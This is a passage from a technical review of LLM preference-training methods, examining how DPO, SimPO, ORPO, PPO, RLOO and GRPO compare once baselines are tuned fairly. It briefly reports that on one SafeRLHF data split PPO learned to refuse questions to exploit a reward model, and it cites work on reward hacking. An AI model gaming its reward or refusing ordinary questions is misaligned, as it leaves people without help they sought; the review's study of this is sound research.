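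Tuning $\beta$ added a further 3.46 points to ORPO and 8.27 to ASFT, again with the 8B model but after SFT on a different dataset. The effect was far larger in summarization, where ASFT's win rate rose by 43.4 points to 87.2%. With $\beta$ fixed at 1, ASFT would have won about 44% of comparisons, not much more than the SFT model's 36%. After these changes, ORPO matched DPO, but ASFT still finished 6 points behind DPO on the 8B model, although the paper's abstract presents both methods as matching it.

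### The search and its results

For the main comparison, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They trained each model with SFT on about 208,000 conversations from UltraChat, then with preference methods on about 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. They also trained the 3B model on Reddit TL;DR summarization, and two Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers without a judge.

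The plan was to try at least six values of $\beta$ with each of four learning rates, from $3\times10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$, for at least 24 runs per method and model. The ranges of $\beta$ differ between methods because $\beta$ multiplies different quantities. The range was 0.001 to 0.1 for DPO and 0.05 to 5 for SimPO on the Llama models.

Each method's best scores are below, in percent. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO have pairwise losses, which depend only on the difference between the scores of the two responses. The other four have pointwise losses, which use separate terms to raise the chosen response's score and lower the rejected one's.

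| Method | Loss | TL;DR, 3B | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled), 3B | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled), 8B | Arena-Hard, 8B | Mathematics, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 35.6 | 5.02 | 10.27 | 2.6 | 24.0 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2 | 11.43 | 26.82 | 19.0 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4 | 11.24 | 28.18 | 19.1 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6 | 10.56 | 27.65 | 21.5 | 31.5 |
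| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2 | 10.67 | 28.25 | 20.9 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6 | 10.36 | 23.15 | 17.3 | 30.8 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8 | 10.33 | 23.21 | 15.1 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4 | 10.62 | 23.19 | 15.2 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2 | 10.63 | 20.82 | 13.5 | 30.8 |

The TL;DR scores run from 87 to 93%. GPT-4 judged 500 summaries per method, so a 91% win rate has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, which is too wide to rank the seven methods above 90%. The 3B model's AlpacaEval scores can't rank the methods either, since the best and worst are only 1.1 points apart. But every method beats the SFT model by a wide margin in every column, so any of the eight would have shown a large gain in a paper that introduced it as a new loss and compared it only with SFT.

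### Pairwise against pointwise losses

If a model gives the chosen response a score of 2 and the rejected one a score of 1, a pairwise loss such as $-\log\sigma(r_w - r_l)$ is 0.31. If both scores rise by 10, the difference is still 1 and the loss is still 0.31. ASFT's pointwise loss, $-\log\sigma(r_w) - \log\sigma(-r_l)$, rises from 1.44 to about 11. It would fall to 0.95 if the scores moved from 2 and 1 to 0.5 and −0.5, even though the model would rank the responses the same way. Training with a pointwise loss therefore partly adjusts the general level of the scores for a prompt.

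On the 8B model, every pairwise method beat every pointwise method on both benchmarks. Gorbatovski and colleagues used a permutation test to check how likely this was to happen by chance. The test ranks all 70 ways of dividing the eight methods into two groups of four by the difference in average score between the groups. If the type of loss made no difference, the division into pairwise and pointwise would be equally likely to have any rank. It ranked first, which gives a p-value of 1/70, or 0.014.

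The p-value of 0.014 is the smallest possible, because there are only 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four. It reflects the clean separation between the groups, not the size of the gap (5.1 points on the length-controlled rate), so a 20-point gap would also have given 0.014. All four measures applied to the 8B model gave the same p-value, but they grade the same eight models, so the four results are far from independent. A second grouping, by whether the score uses odds or a reference policy, showed no consistent difference. The p-value is not adjusted for testing more than one grouping.

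The repetitions on other models are more convincing. Every pairwise method also beat every pointwise one on both benchmarks with Mistral 7B, and in average mathematics score with Qwen 14B. The evidence from smaller models is mixed. For the 3B model, the p-value was 0.057 on the length-controlled rate but 0.014 on two other measures, and for Qwen 7B the two groups' results overlap.

ORPO and ASFT are an even cleaner comparison because they use the same log-odds score, ORPO in a pairwise loss and ASFT in a pointwise one. They finished 7.4 points apart on the 8B model. Gorbatovski and colleagues repeated the comparison on the Qwen models with two other scores from recent papers. The pairwise version did better all four times, by 0.2 to 2.4 points.

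Their explanation is that a model of limited capacity can't both adjust the general level of its scores and learn to rank difficult pairs. It has capacity to spare on easy tasks and can do neither well on very hard ones, so a gap should appear only on tasks of intermediate difficulty. A simulation with tiny neural networks showed this pattern. But they had no separate measure of how difficult each real task was for each model, so a tie on the 3B model fits the explanation whatever caused it.

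### Does any method beat a tuned DPO?

Some offline methods scored higher than DPO even after DPO was tuned. On the 8B model, DPO came last of the four pairwise methods on both benchmarks. ORPO led on the length-controlled rate by 1.4 points and SimPO led on Arena-Hard by 2.5. On Mistral, IPO had the best length-controlled rate and SimPO the best Arena-Hard score.

None of these leads is secure. Each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so ORPO's 1.4-point advantage could be anything from a true deficit of about 1 point to a true advantage of nearly 4. Because each score comes from a single training run, the standard errors account only for the choice of test prompts and leave out variation between training seeds. A separate study of twenty DPO variants has measured that variation.

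The ranking of the methods also changes from one test to the next. DPO had the best length-controlled rate on the 3B model and the best mathematics average at both sizes, although at 14B it led ORPO by only 0.01 points. On Mistral, SimPO was more than 6 points ahead of IPO on Arena-Hard but 1.5 points behind it on the length-controlled rate. The ranking also depends on the starting model. When Gorbatovski and colleagues used only 1 to 5% of UltraChat for SFT, DPO and IPO did better than the other methods, and at 3% ASFT overtook ORPO and SimPO.

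The study shows that no method consistently beat DPO, and that any advantage over a tuned DPO is probably a few points at most in these settings. This casts doubt on papers that claim larger gains.

### The best of 24 noisy scores

Choosing the best score from a search over settings also tends to overstate a method's performance. Suppose that all 24 settings of a method would average 25 points over many runs, but that single scores vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest of the 24 scores will be about 27, because the largest of 24 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.95 standard deviations above the mean. The extra 2 points are luck, and a new run at the winning setting would score 25 on average.

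In practice, some settings are too poor to win. If only five are in contention, the expected error is about 1.2 points instead of 2. Careful tuning doesn't remove this error, which grows with the number of settings tried. It affects the length-controlled scores above because Gorbatovski and colleagues reported each method's best score on the same benchmark they used to choose its setting.

If two methods get the same number of tries and their scores are equally noisy, the two errors cancel on average. An unequal search gives the method with more tries an advantage. The search here was not fully equal. The Llama runs omitted the lowest learning rate for DPO and IPO because results had been getting worse in that direction. The SimPO runs on the 8B model used only one learning rate, close to that of earlier work on the same data. By my count, this left 7 settings for SimPO, 18 each for DPO and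 IPO, 24 for ORPO and between 24 and 36 for each pointwise method.

If all settings were equally good and scores had 1 point of noise, the best score would overstate performance by about 1.4 points for SimPO and 2.1 points for NCA, which had the most settings. The pointwise methods had at least as many chances as the pairwise ones to score high by luck and still scored lower, so unequal search sizes can't explain the gap.

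The limited range of learning rates in the search is a more serious concern. On the 8B model, APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO all did best at the lowest rate tested, and DPO and IPO did best at the highest, so rates outside the range may work better. A wider search could have narrowed or widened the gap between the two groups.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also averaged each method's three best settings, to check that no single lucky run was behind the results:

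| Method (8B model) | Best setting | Average of the best three |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | 28.18 | 27.07 |
| SimPO | 27.65 | 26.99 |
| DPO | 26.82 | 26.16 |
| ORPO | 28.25 | 25.67 |
| Cal-DPO | 23.19 | 22.75 |
| APO-Zero | 23.15 | 22.52 |
| NCA | 23.21 | 22.51 |
| ASFT | 20.82 | 20.26 |

The gap between pairwise and pointwise losses clearly holds under this check, but ORPO loses its first place. Its second- and third-best settings average only 24.4, almost 4 points below its best, which puts it behind DPO on the three-setting average. Either ORPO needs very precise tuning or its top score was partly luck, and repeated runs at its best setting would be needed to tell which.

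The check reduces the selection error but doesn't remove it, because the best three of the 24 settings are also chosen by their scores. In the example with 24 equally good settings, the average of the best three would still be about 1.6 points too high.

### SimPO's lead over DPO in 2024

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, had reported much larger differences. SimPO replaces DPO's log-ratio with the average log-probability per token and requires the chosen response to win by a margin $\gamma$:

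$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\Big),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. They tested it on two models that they had put through SFT themselves ("Base") and on two that their developers had already trained to follow instructions ("Instruct").

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled): DPO | SimPO | Arena-Hard: DPO | SimPO |
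|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Base, 7B | 15.1 | 21.5 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
| Mistral Instruct, 7B | 26.8 | 32.1 | 16.3 | 21.0 |
| Llama 3 Base, 8B | 18.2 | 22.0 | 15.9 | 23.4 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 8B | 40.3 | 44.7 | 32.6 | 33.8 |

SimPO leads by 3.8 to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 1.2 to 7.5 on Arena-Hard. The closest match in the later study is Llama 3.1 8B, also trained on UltraChat and UltraFeedback, where it leads by 0.8 and 2.5 points.

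Meng and colleagues tuned their baselines, searching the learning rate separately for every method. They warned that earlier papers may have underestimated the importance of tuning, and found that many DPO variants had no advantage over DPO. But the search grid was larger for SimPO than for DPO. The grid for DPO had three values of $\beta$ (0.01, 0.05 and 0.1) and four learning rates, which makes 12 combinations. The grid for SimPO had two values of $\beta$, six of $\gamma$ and the same four learning rates, which makes 48 if they ran them all.

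The extra tries alone can't explain leads this large. With noise of 1 point, the best of 48 equally good settings would score only about 0.6 points higher than the best of 12. The range of $\beta$ is a more likely cause. Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best DPO results at a $\beta$ of 0.003 on Llama 8B and 0.005 on Mistral, both below the lowest value tried for DPO in 2024. Meng and colleagues themselves noticed that a smaller $\beta$ could raise the AlpacaEval score on Mistral Base.

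SimPO's margin, $\gamma$, is a legitimate part of the method, but it gave SimPO another setting to tune. On Mistral Base, most of SimPO's 6.4-point lead over DPO depended on choosing the margin well. With $\gamma$ at 0, SimPO scored 16.8, only 1.7 points above DPO.

The later study used a newer Llama model and a different SFT recipe, and its SFT model scored 10.3 on AlpacaEval 2 before preference training, compared with 6.2 in 2024. Its results therefore can't prove that a poorly tuned DPO explains the whole difference. The study also didn't include the Instruct models, for which Meng and colleagues generated new pairs from the starting model itself, so SimPO's advantage on those models may well be real.

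### What a fair DPO baseline requires

A DPO baseline needs the same starting model and preference pairs as the new method, and a wide search for $\beta$. In experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues, the best value varied more than 30-fold, from 0.003 for chat on Llama 8B to 0.1 for mathematics on Qwen 7B. A search should therefore start with widely spaced values, vary the learning rate along with $\beta$, and extend the range whenever the best result is at an edge. They also found that the score depended on the ratio of learning rate to $\beta$ in much the same way on the 3B and 8B models, so a developer might first narrow the range on a small model, using less compute.

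Published defaults cannot replace this search, including for the new method. Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of 2.0 to 2.5 and a $\gamma$ of 0.5 to 1.5 for SimPO. In the later study, SimPO's best $\beta$ was 2 on Mistral, 1 on Llama 8B and 20 in mathematics.

Both methods should get the same number of runs. If the new method has an additional setting, DPO's runs can cover a finer grid. Researchers should choose the settings on one set of prompts, retrain the best configuration of each method with several new seeds, and report results on a different set of prompts. Retraining takes little compute compared with a search of 24 runs per method, and it removes most of the luck that the search selected for.

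The preference data also need to resemble the data the new method is meant for. In Alfano and colleagues' control tasks, where the true reward is known, most of the eight existing methods they tested struggled when labels were noisy or the stored examples varied in quality. A loss designed for noisy labels could tie with a well-tuned DPO on UltraFeedback and still be better on a dataset with many labeling errors.

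## PPO as the online baseline, before and after tuning

PPO is a difficult baseline to set up. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a PPO pipeline often has a dozen or more interacting choices, including the KL coefficient, the reward scale and the sampling temperature. A few poor choices can make any offline method look good in comparison.

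Two papers from 2024 show how much tuning can matter. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues asked why PPO had produced the most successful chat models while DPO led many academic benchmarks. They found that a well-tuned PPO beat DPO on dialogue and code. Ahmadian and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the same Anthropic dialogue data, but their DPO model won 62% of comparisons with the dataset's preferred answers and their PPO model 32%.

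### A response missing from the data

Xu and colleagues begin with a theoretical argument against DPO. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The reference policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ a probability of 0.5 each and $y_3$ a probability of 0. The dataset holds a single pair, in which $y_1$ beat $y_2$. Let $a$ and $b$ be the trained model's probabilities for $y_1$ and $y_2$. The two reference probabilities are equal and cancel, so the DPO loss is

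$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{a}{b}\Big) = \log\Big(1 + \Big(\frac{b}{a}\Big)^{\beta}\Big).$$

This loss reaches its minimum of 0 when $b = 0$, for any positive $a$. A model with probabilities 0.1, 0 and 0.9 therefore achieves the minimum loss, even though 90% of its answers are a response that appears in no comparison.

PPO can't learn that policy. Its objective subtracts $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the model to the reference policy for every sampled response, and the reference policy gives $y_3$ zero probability. Any probability on $y_3$ makes the penalty infinite, so the best policy always answers $y_1$. Xu and colleagues use this example to prove that the policies PPO can learn with a reward model fitted to the pairs are a proper subset of those that minimize the DPO loss.

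The second half of the theorem requires the reference probability of $y_3$ to be zero, but a language model gives every text a positive probability. Suppose the reference probability of $y_3$ is one in a million. The penalty is then finite, and the fitted reward model could give $y_3$ any score because the pair contains no information about it. At $\beta = 0.1$, a score about 1.5 higher than that of $y_1$ is enough for the optimal policy to choose $y_3$ nine times as often as $y_1$. PPO would then arrive at the same bad policy. More generally, if all reference probabilities are positive, any policy that minimizes the DPO loss corresponds to a reward model that fits the pairs equally well, so PPO could reach that policy too.

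Training also may not lead to a given minimum of the loss. If a model stored an independent score (a logit) for each of the three responses, DPO would raise the score of $y_1$, lower that of $y_2$ and leave that of $y_3$ unchanged, and the probability of $y_3$ would shrink. Real networks share parameters between responses, so training on one pair also changes the probability of others, as in likelihood displacement.

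Xu and colleagues tested this with small neural networks, eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some responses outside the data, but PPO still learned the best policy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty. This supports a weaker claim than the theorem, that DPO has less protection than PPO against drifting toward responses outside the data. PPO applies its penalty to whatever the model generates, while DPO's loss involves only the stored responses.

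### Three settings that made PPO work

The paper's practical half is more useful for choosing a baseline. Xu and colleagues started from an open-source PPO implementation and identified three changes that mattered most.

One is advantage normalization. PPO scales each update by an advantage, the amount by which the reward exceeded the critic's prediction. Normalization subtracts the batch average from the advantages and divides the results by their standard deviation. In the coding tasks, a program received a reward of 10 if it passed all tests and 0 otherwise. If one program in ten passes and the critic predicts the same reward for all of them, the normalized advantages are +3 for a pass and −0.33 for a failure. These values would be the same if the reward for a pass were 1 or 100, so the size of the updates no longer depends on an arbitrary reward scale.

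Increasing the batch from 64 responses to 512 also helps, most of all when success is rare. If one program in a hundred passes, a batch of 64 contains no passing program 53% of the time, and the model then has no example of what it should do more often. With a batch of 512, this happens less than 1% of the time.

Xu and colleagues also update the reference model during training. Its parameters become a moving average of the policy's, so it slowly follows the policy. They reason that a fixed reference would hold the model too close to its SFT starting point on difficult tasks. However, updating the reference also loosens the KL constraint, since the penalty no longer measures the full distance from the SFT model. Some of the gain may come from allowing PPO to move further from that model.

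The three changes were added one after another. The dialogue scores below come from a separate reward model not used in training. The APPS scores are the percentage of programming problems solved by at least one of five generated programs, and the CodeContests scores are the same measure with 1,000 programs. The dialogue model has 7 billion parameters and the coding model has 34 billion.

| Training | Dialogue reward | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
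|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.532 | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 | 12.0 |
| PPO, batch of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 7.7 |
| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 | 15.4 |
| + batch of 512 | 0.716 | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 | 19.6 |
| + moving reference | 0.718 | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 | 21.4 |

On code, the first PPO run did worse than the SFT model it started from, solving fewer than half as many introductory problems. Advantage normalization brought PPO roughly level with that model on APPS, and adding the larger batch put it clearly ahead on every coding measure. Xu and colleagues credit the large batch with the biggest benefit, but in these figures advantage normalization produced a larger gain on every coding measure. The order of the changes may have affected this, because each one was added to a run that already included the previous ones.

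On dialogue, the three changes together added only 0.012. The KL coefficient mattered far more. In a separate test, doubling $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered PPO's score from 0.718 to 0.629, a drop about seven times as large as the gain from the three changes. The settings that Xu and colleagues found decisive were thus decisive for code, where rewards are rare and all-or-nothing, but much less so for dialogue.

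PPO can also fail because of details that papers seldom mention. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) lists more than 20 of them from its reproduction of OpenAI's early summarization work. One is to turn off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same model assigns a different probability to the same text each time, which makes the KL penalty unreliable and distorts the ratio that PPO uses to limit its updates.

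Another detail is the token that marks the end of a text. Many programs also use it as padding to bring all texts to equal length, and then ignore padding during SFT, so the model never learns to stop and its summaries often run on. The token also affects PPO in Huang and colleagues' pipeline, because the reward comes from the score at that token. In one example, the reward model's output was 0.65 at the end token and as low as −7.04 at earlier ones. With these details right, Huang and colleagues trained PPO at three model sizes, with four seeds each and a single learning rate for every stage, and the larger models benefited more. PPO therefore needs a correct implementation, but not always an enormous hyperparameter search.

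### Tuned PPO against DPO

In dialogue, DPO reached a reward of 0.611 and PPO reached 0.718. Xu and colleagues also ran iterative DPO, using a reward model to label the new responses. This raised DPO's reward to 0.678, closing more than half of the gap to PPO.

GPT-4's judgments also favor PPO, but less decisively. On 100 prompts, it preferred PPO's answer to DPO's 42 times and DPO's 30 times, with 28 ties. If either answer were equally likely to be preferred, a split at least this uneven across the 72 prompts without ties would occur about one time in five. GPT-4 preferred PPO to iterative DPO by 36 to 28. Human judges also favored PPO, by 45% to 29% over DPO and by 38% to 33% over iterative DPO.

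The SafeRLHF dataset is used to test whether a model can be both safe and helpful. Its labels show which of two responses is more helpful, which is safer, and whether each is safe. Xu and colleagues treated the more helpful response as the preferred one if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. In their main comparison with Llama 2, 99.5% of PPO's responses and 95.8% of DPO's were safe. PPO's responses were also more helpful, scoring +1.69 compared with −2.86 for DPO's, on a scale where 0 is the level of a model released with the dataset.

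But the two models had trained on different pairs. The DPO run used only those with one safe and one unsafe response, while PPO's reward model learned from all of them. The paper's appendix has results for both methods on each version of the data:

| Training pairs | DPO: helpfulness | DPO: safe responses | PPO: helpfulness | PPO: safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | −1.62 | 71.8% | +1.69 | 99.5% |
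| Without pairs of two unsafe responses | +2.46 | 80.8% | +5.88 | 92.6% |
| Only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response | −2.86 | 95.8% | −8.04 | 94.9% |

PPO did much better on the first two versions of the data, even though DPO had extra SFT on the dataset's safe responses and the PPO run on all pairs did not. On the last version, DPO did better on both measures. The reward model there was trained only on comparisons between safe and unsafe responses, and PPO learned to refuse questions, since a refusal is always safe. Tuning PPO well can't make up for a reward model that has learned the wrong thing, and may lead PPO to exploit its errors more thoroughly.

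Iterative DPO reached 99.9% safe responses after four rounds, slightly more than PPO, but its helpfulness stayed at about −3. New responses therefore fixed DPO's safety problem, but PPO was still more helpful.

The largest differences are in programming. The APPS scores are again for the introductory problems. For CodeContests, each model generated 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten after checking them on public tests.

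| Task and model | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, 7B | 30.0 | 20.9 | 29.4 |
| APPS, 13B | 33.7 | 33.0 | 36.4 |
| APPS, 34B | 38.6 | 34.2 | 44.4 |
| CodeContests, 34B | 15.2 | 3.2 | 22.4 |

Ordinary offline DPO, trained on correct and incorrect programs from CodeContests, solved no problems and wrote mostly meaningless code. PPO's 22.4% exceeded the 16.4% of AlphaCode, a specialized 41-billion-parameter system from 2022. With the 7B model, however, even tuned PPO did slightly worse than SFT on the introductory problems and both harder levels.

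PPO received the exact test results as its reward, not scores from a reward model trained on human labels, so these comparisons are not quite between two ways of using the same preference data. The results show what reinforcement learning can do with a nearly perfect reward, but they are weak evidence of how well it works with a noisy one.

DPO also got much less tuning. Xu and colleagues searched over its batch size but kept the learning rate at $10^{-6}$ and $\beta$ at 0.1. Trying $\beta$ at 0.05 and 0.2 made little difference, but Gorbatovski and colleagues later got their best chat results at 0.003 and 0.005. On code, Xu and colleagues trained PPO for 16 epochs and kept the best checkpoint, but stopped DPO after one epoch because its performance was deteriorating. The DPO run ended at 0% when its starting model solved 15%, so it failed, as the first PPO run on APPS had. The 2023 DPO paper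 compared DPO with PPO models that may have been weak, and the comparison by Xu and colleagues partly has the reverse problem.

### The case for something simpler than PPO

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that RLHF doesn't have the problem PPO was developed to solve, which is that a noisy update can ruin training when a system starts from random behavior. After SFT, a model already produces reasonable text and puts most of its probability on a few tokens. In their Llama model, the most likely token had about 60% of the probability at most steps, and the top 16 had over 90%.

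PPO uses a critic to reduce noise in its updates. After each token, the critic predicts what reward the finished response will get. A setting called $\lambda$ controls how much training relies on these predictions. At $\lambda = 1$, each update uses the reward the response received. Lower values partly replace that reward with the critic's predictions, which makes updates less noisy but adds the critic's errors. When Ahmadian and colleagues varied $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, the reward rose steadily and was highest at 1. PPO's clipping, which limits the size of each update, took effect less than 5% of the time, and removing it did no harm.

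Without these parts, PPO is close to REINFORCE. Their preferred version is RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which samples $k$ responses to each prompt and, to reduce variance, subtracts from each response's score the average score of the other $k - 1$. In the earlier example with scores of 3, 4, 5 and 8, the response that scored 8 gets a weight of 8 − 4 = +4 in the update, and the response that scored 3 gets 3 − 5.67 = −2.67. GRPO subtracts the average of all four scores, 5, which gives +3 and −2, or ¾ of RLOO's values. The larger difference is that GRPO also normalizes the scores within each group and keeps PPO's clipping, while RLOO does neither.

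The win rates below are percentages, as judged by GPT-4, against the human-written summaries or the dataset's preferred answers. "Vanilla policy gradient" is PPO with $\lambda = 1$ and no clipping.

| Method | Summarization, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
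| REINFORCE with a moving average as $b$ | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

Whether offline training looks better than online training at dialogue depends on the online algorithm. DPO, the offline method, does much better than PPO. It does worse than RLOO in every column, although its 2.2-point deficit to the best RLOO on Llama is small enough to be chance with 1,000 test prompts.

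The PPO runs look weak. The PPO model's dialogue answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 61 for RLOO and 104 for DPO, which suggests that something went wrong in training. On Llama, vanilla policy gradient also scored 20 points higher than PPO. Since removing the clipping made little difference, most of that gap probably comes from $\lambda$, which is a PPO setting and not a separate algorithm. Xu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1, so their PPO is closer to what Ahmadian and colleagues call vanilla policy gradient than to what that group calls PPO. This may explain much of the contradiction between the two papers.

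Two differences in budget also favored RLOO. Ahmadian and colleagues tried three learning rates for it and two for PPO, though the extra rate was the highest and they used the lowest for every method. More importantly, RLOO with four responses per prompt trains on more samples per step than a method that draws one. REINFORCE with a moving average is the better comparison for PPO, and it leads vanilla policy gradient by at most 3 points.

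The evidence that RLOO is more efficient than PPO is stronger than the evidence that it performs better. RLOO needs no critic, so it keeps one fewer large model in memory. In Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024), RLOO used 50 to 70% less GPU memory than PPO and ran two to three times as fast, but its win rate was only competitive with PPO's. RLOO also consistently beat DPO in that work.

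### Google's ranking of seventeen algorithms

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, ran a much larger comparison at Google. They describe it as a benchmark of seventeen algorithms, with more than 3,500 training runs on 2-billion-parameter Gemma models. For each algorithm they chose three settings and tried three values of each, which gives 27 combinations. They name IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and best-of-N cloning as the consistent leaders. (Best-of-N cloning trains a model to imitate the outputs of best-of-N.)

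These are win rates in percent against the SFT model for the leaders and PPO, with a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model as judge:

| Algorithm | Summarization | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| DPO, run online | 69 | 69 |
| REINFORCE with a variance-reduction baseline | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68 | 58 |
| REINFORCE | 64 | 67 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |

Spangher and colleagues implemented DPO online and collected new preferences during training, so their DPO model learned from fresh responses, as the PPO model did. DPO's lead over PPO of 10 points or more therefore doesn't show that an offline method beats PPO. The result suggests that DPO's loss can work well when the responses are fresh, which agrees with the gains that Xu and colleagues saw from iterative DPO.

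IPO's results are harder to interpret because the paper describes only DPO as online. If IPO ran offline, then an offline method beat PPO in summarization and lost to it in dialogue. IPO scored 51% in dialogue, barely better than the SFT model, which is hard to reconcile with its place among the consistent leaders.

The study gave every algorithm the same search budget, which is a strength, but equal budgets don't guarantee equally good tuning. The PPO search covered the learning rate, KL weight and sampling temperature. It left out $\lambda$, as well as batch size, advantage normalization and a moving reference, the three changes that had greatly improved PPO on the coding tasks. In dialogue, the best learning rate for PPO and most of the other algorithms was the lowest one tried, so an even lower one might have worked better.

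With 200 prompts per comparison, each win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points. PPO's 17-point deficit to GRPO in summarization is well beyond that, but its 6-point deficit to plain REINFORCE is not. GRPO also sampled 10 or 20 responses per prompt in its best summarization and dialogue runs. The ranking is therefore good evidence that a strong model is easier to find with a modest search using GRPO or REINFORCE than using PPO, at least at 2 billion parameters. Spangher and colleagues note that focusing on a single algorithm might get more out of it than their broad survey did.

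### Which algorithm recent papers compare with

No single algorithm has replaced PPO as the reference. The choice in papers from 2025 and 2026 seems to depend on what they study.

PPO remains common in research on reward models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) keeps PPO as the training algorithm and compares ways of building the reward model. This works if PPO is adequate for every reward model compared, even if another algorithm would be better.

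Papers that propose a new algorithm tend to use RLOO or GRPO as baselines, sometimes alongside PPO. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) compares its method with RLOO on preference training, and with GRPO in a test of how many updates a model can take from one batch of samples. With eight or more updates per batch, GRPO collapsed on most of the models. *SPPO* (2026) adapts PPO to long reasoning tasks but still includes RLOO runs as baselines. Asghari and colleagues used a variant of REINFORCE for their RLHF pipelines in 2026.

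These papers differ just as much in how they tune the baseline. The RLHF experiments in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization* use a software library's default settings, with two responses per prompt. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) instead searches widely for good PPO settings on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, then uses them as the starting point for GRPO and the paper's own methods. A win over PPO is more convincing when the main search was done on PPO than when PPO ran with default settings.

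GRPO and RLOO remove the critic and its settings, but they still need tuning. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* rates GRPO's tuning burden as moderate to high. If all responses in a group get the same reward, for example, they provide no signal about which was better, so group size and variety matter.

### What "beats PPO" can mean

In the dialogue experiment that Xu and colleagues ran, PPO scored 0.718 at $\beta = 0.1$, 0.629 at $\beta = 0.2$, and 0.602 when they used only one subset of the preference data. A new offline method that scored 0.65 would lose clearly to the first of these baselines but beat the other two. All three are PPO on the same starting model, and a results table might label each of them simply "PPO".

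The reward model can have a similar effect. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), a study of how to evaluate reward models, PPO performed similarly well with every reward model of at least decent quality, about as well as Tulu 3 8B DPO, a comparable public model, and the best PPO model beat it. But results dropped significantly when the reward model and the policy started from different models (Llama Instruct for the reward model and a Tulu SFT model for the policy), or when the reward model was trained on different prompts than PPO used. The drop persisted with another KL coefficient. An offline method that beats PPO run with a mismatched reward model has therefore beaten a poorly configured baseline, and the reward model's benchmark accuracy might not reveal the problem.

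PPO should at least beat the SFT model it started from. On the introductory APPS problems, the first PPO run scored more than 20 points below the SFT model, so an offline method could have beaten it without improving on SFT. RLOO is a useful second check because it can use the same reward model and has no critic, $\lambda$ or clipping to set wrongly. If an offline method beats PPO but loses to RLOO, the PPO run was probably weak, and beating it is not evidence that offline training is as good as online training.

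## Online and offline training at equal distance from the starting model

Tang and colleagues used the same loss on stored and newly generated responses instead of using PPO, so their results don't depend on how well PPO was tuned. Their online models still did better on all four tasks, and they spent most of the paper investigating why.

### One loss, two sources of responses

They used the loss from IPO, an offline method with the same log-ratios as DPO. For each pair it is

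$$\Big(\beta\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big] - \tfrac12\Big)^2.$$

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios grows. IPO's loss reaches zero when the gap is $1/(2\beta)$, which is 5 at $\beta = 0.1$, and rises if the gap grows further.

Tang and colleagues first trained a "gold" preference model with 11 billion parameters on an existing dataset of human comparisons. Given a prompt and two responses, it predicts which response people would prefer. They relabeled all the stored pairs with this model and treated its judgments as the ground truth for later measurements.

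The offline runs trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on the relabeled pairs. The online runs trained a proxy preference model of the same size on those pairs, then used it to judge fresh responses from the policy. This is fixed-label training, so the online runs had no extra gold labels. The score is the policy's win rate on 2,048 prompts, judged by the gold model, against a fixed opponent that was trained online with the gold model.

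The hyperparameter search for offline training covered three learning rates, three values of $\beta$ and two training lengths, with all the results pooled. Online training used one setting throughout, taken from earlier work with extensive tuning on summarization. That setting was therefore not arbitrary, but online training was not tuned on the other three tasks.

### KL divergence as a budget

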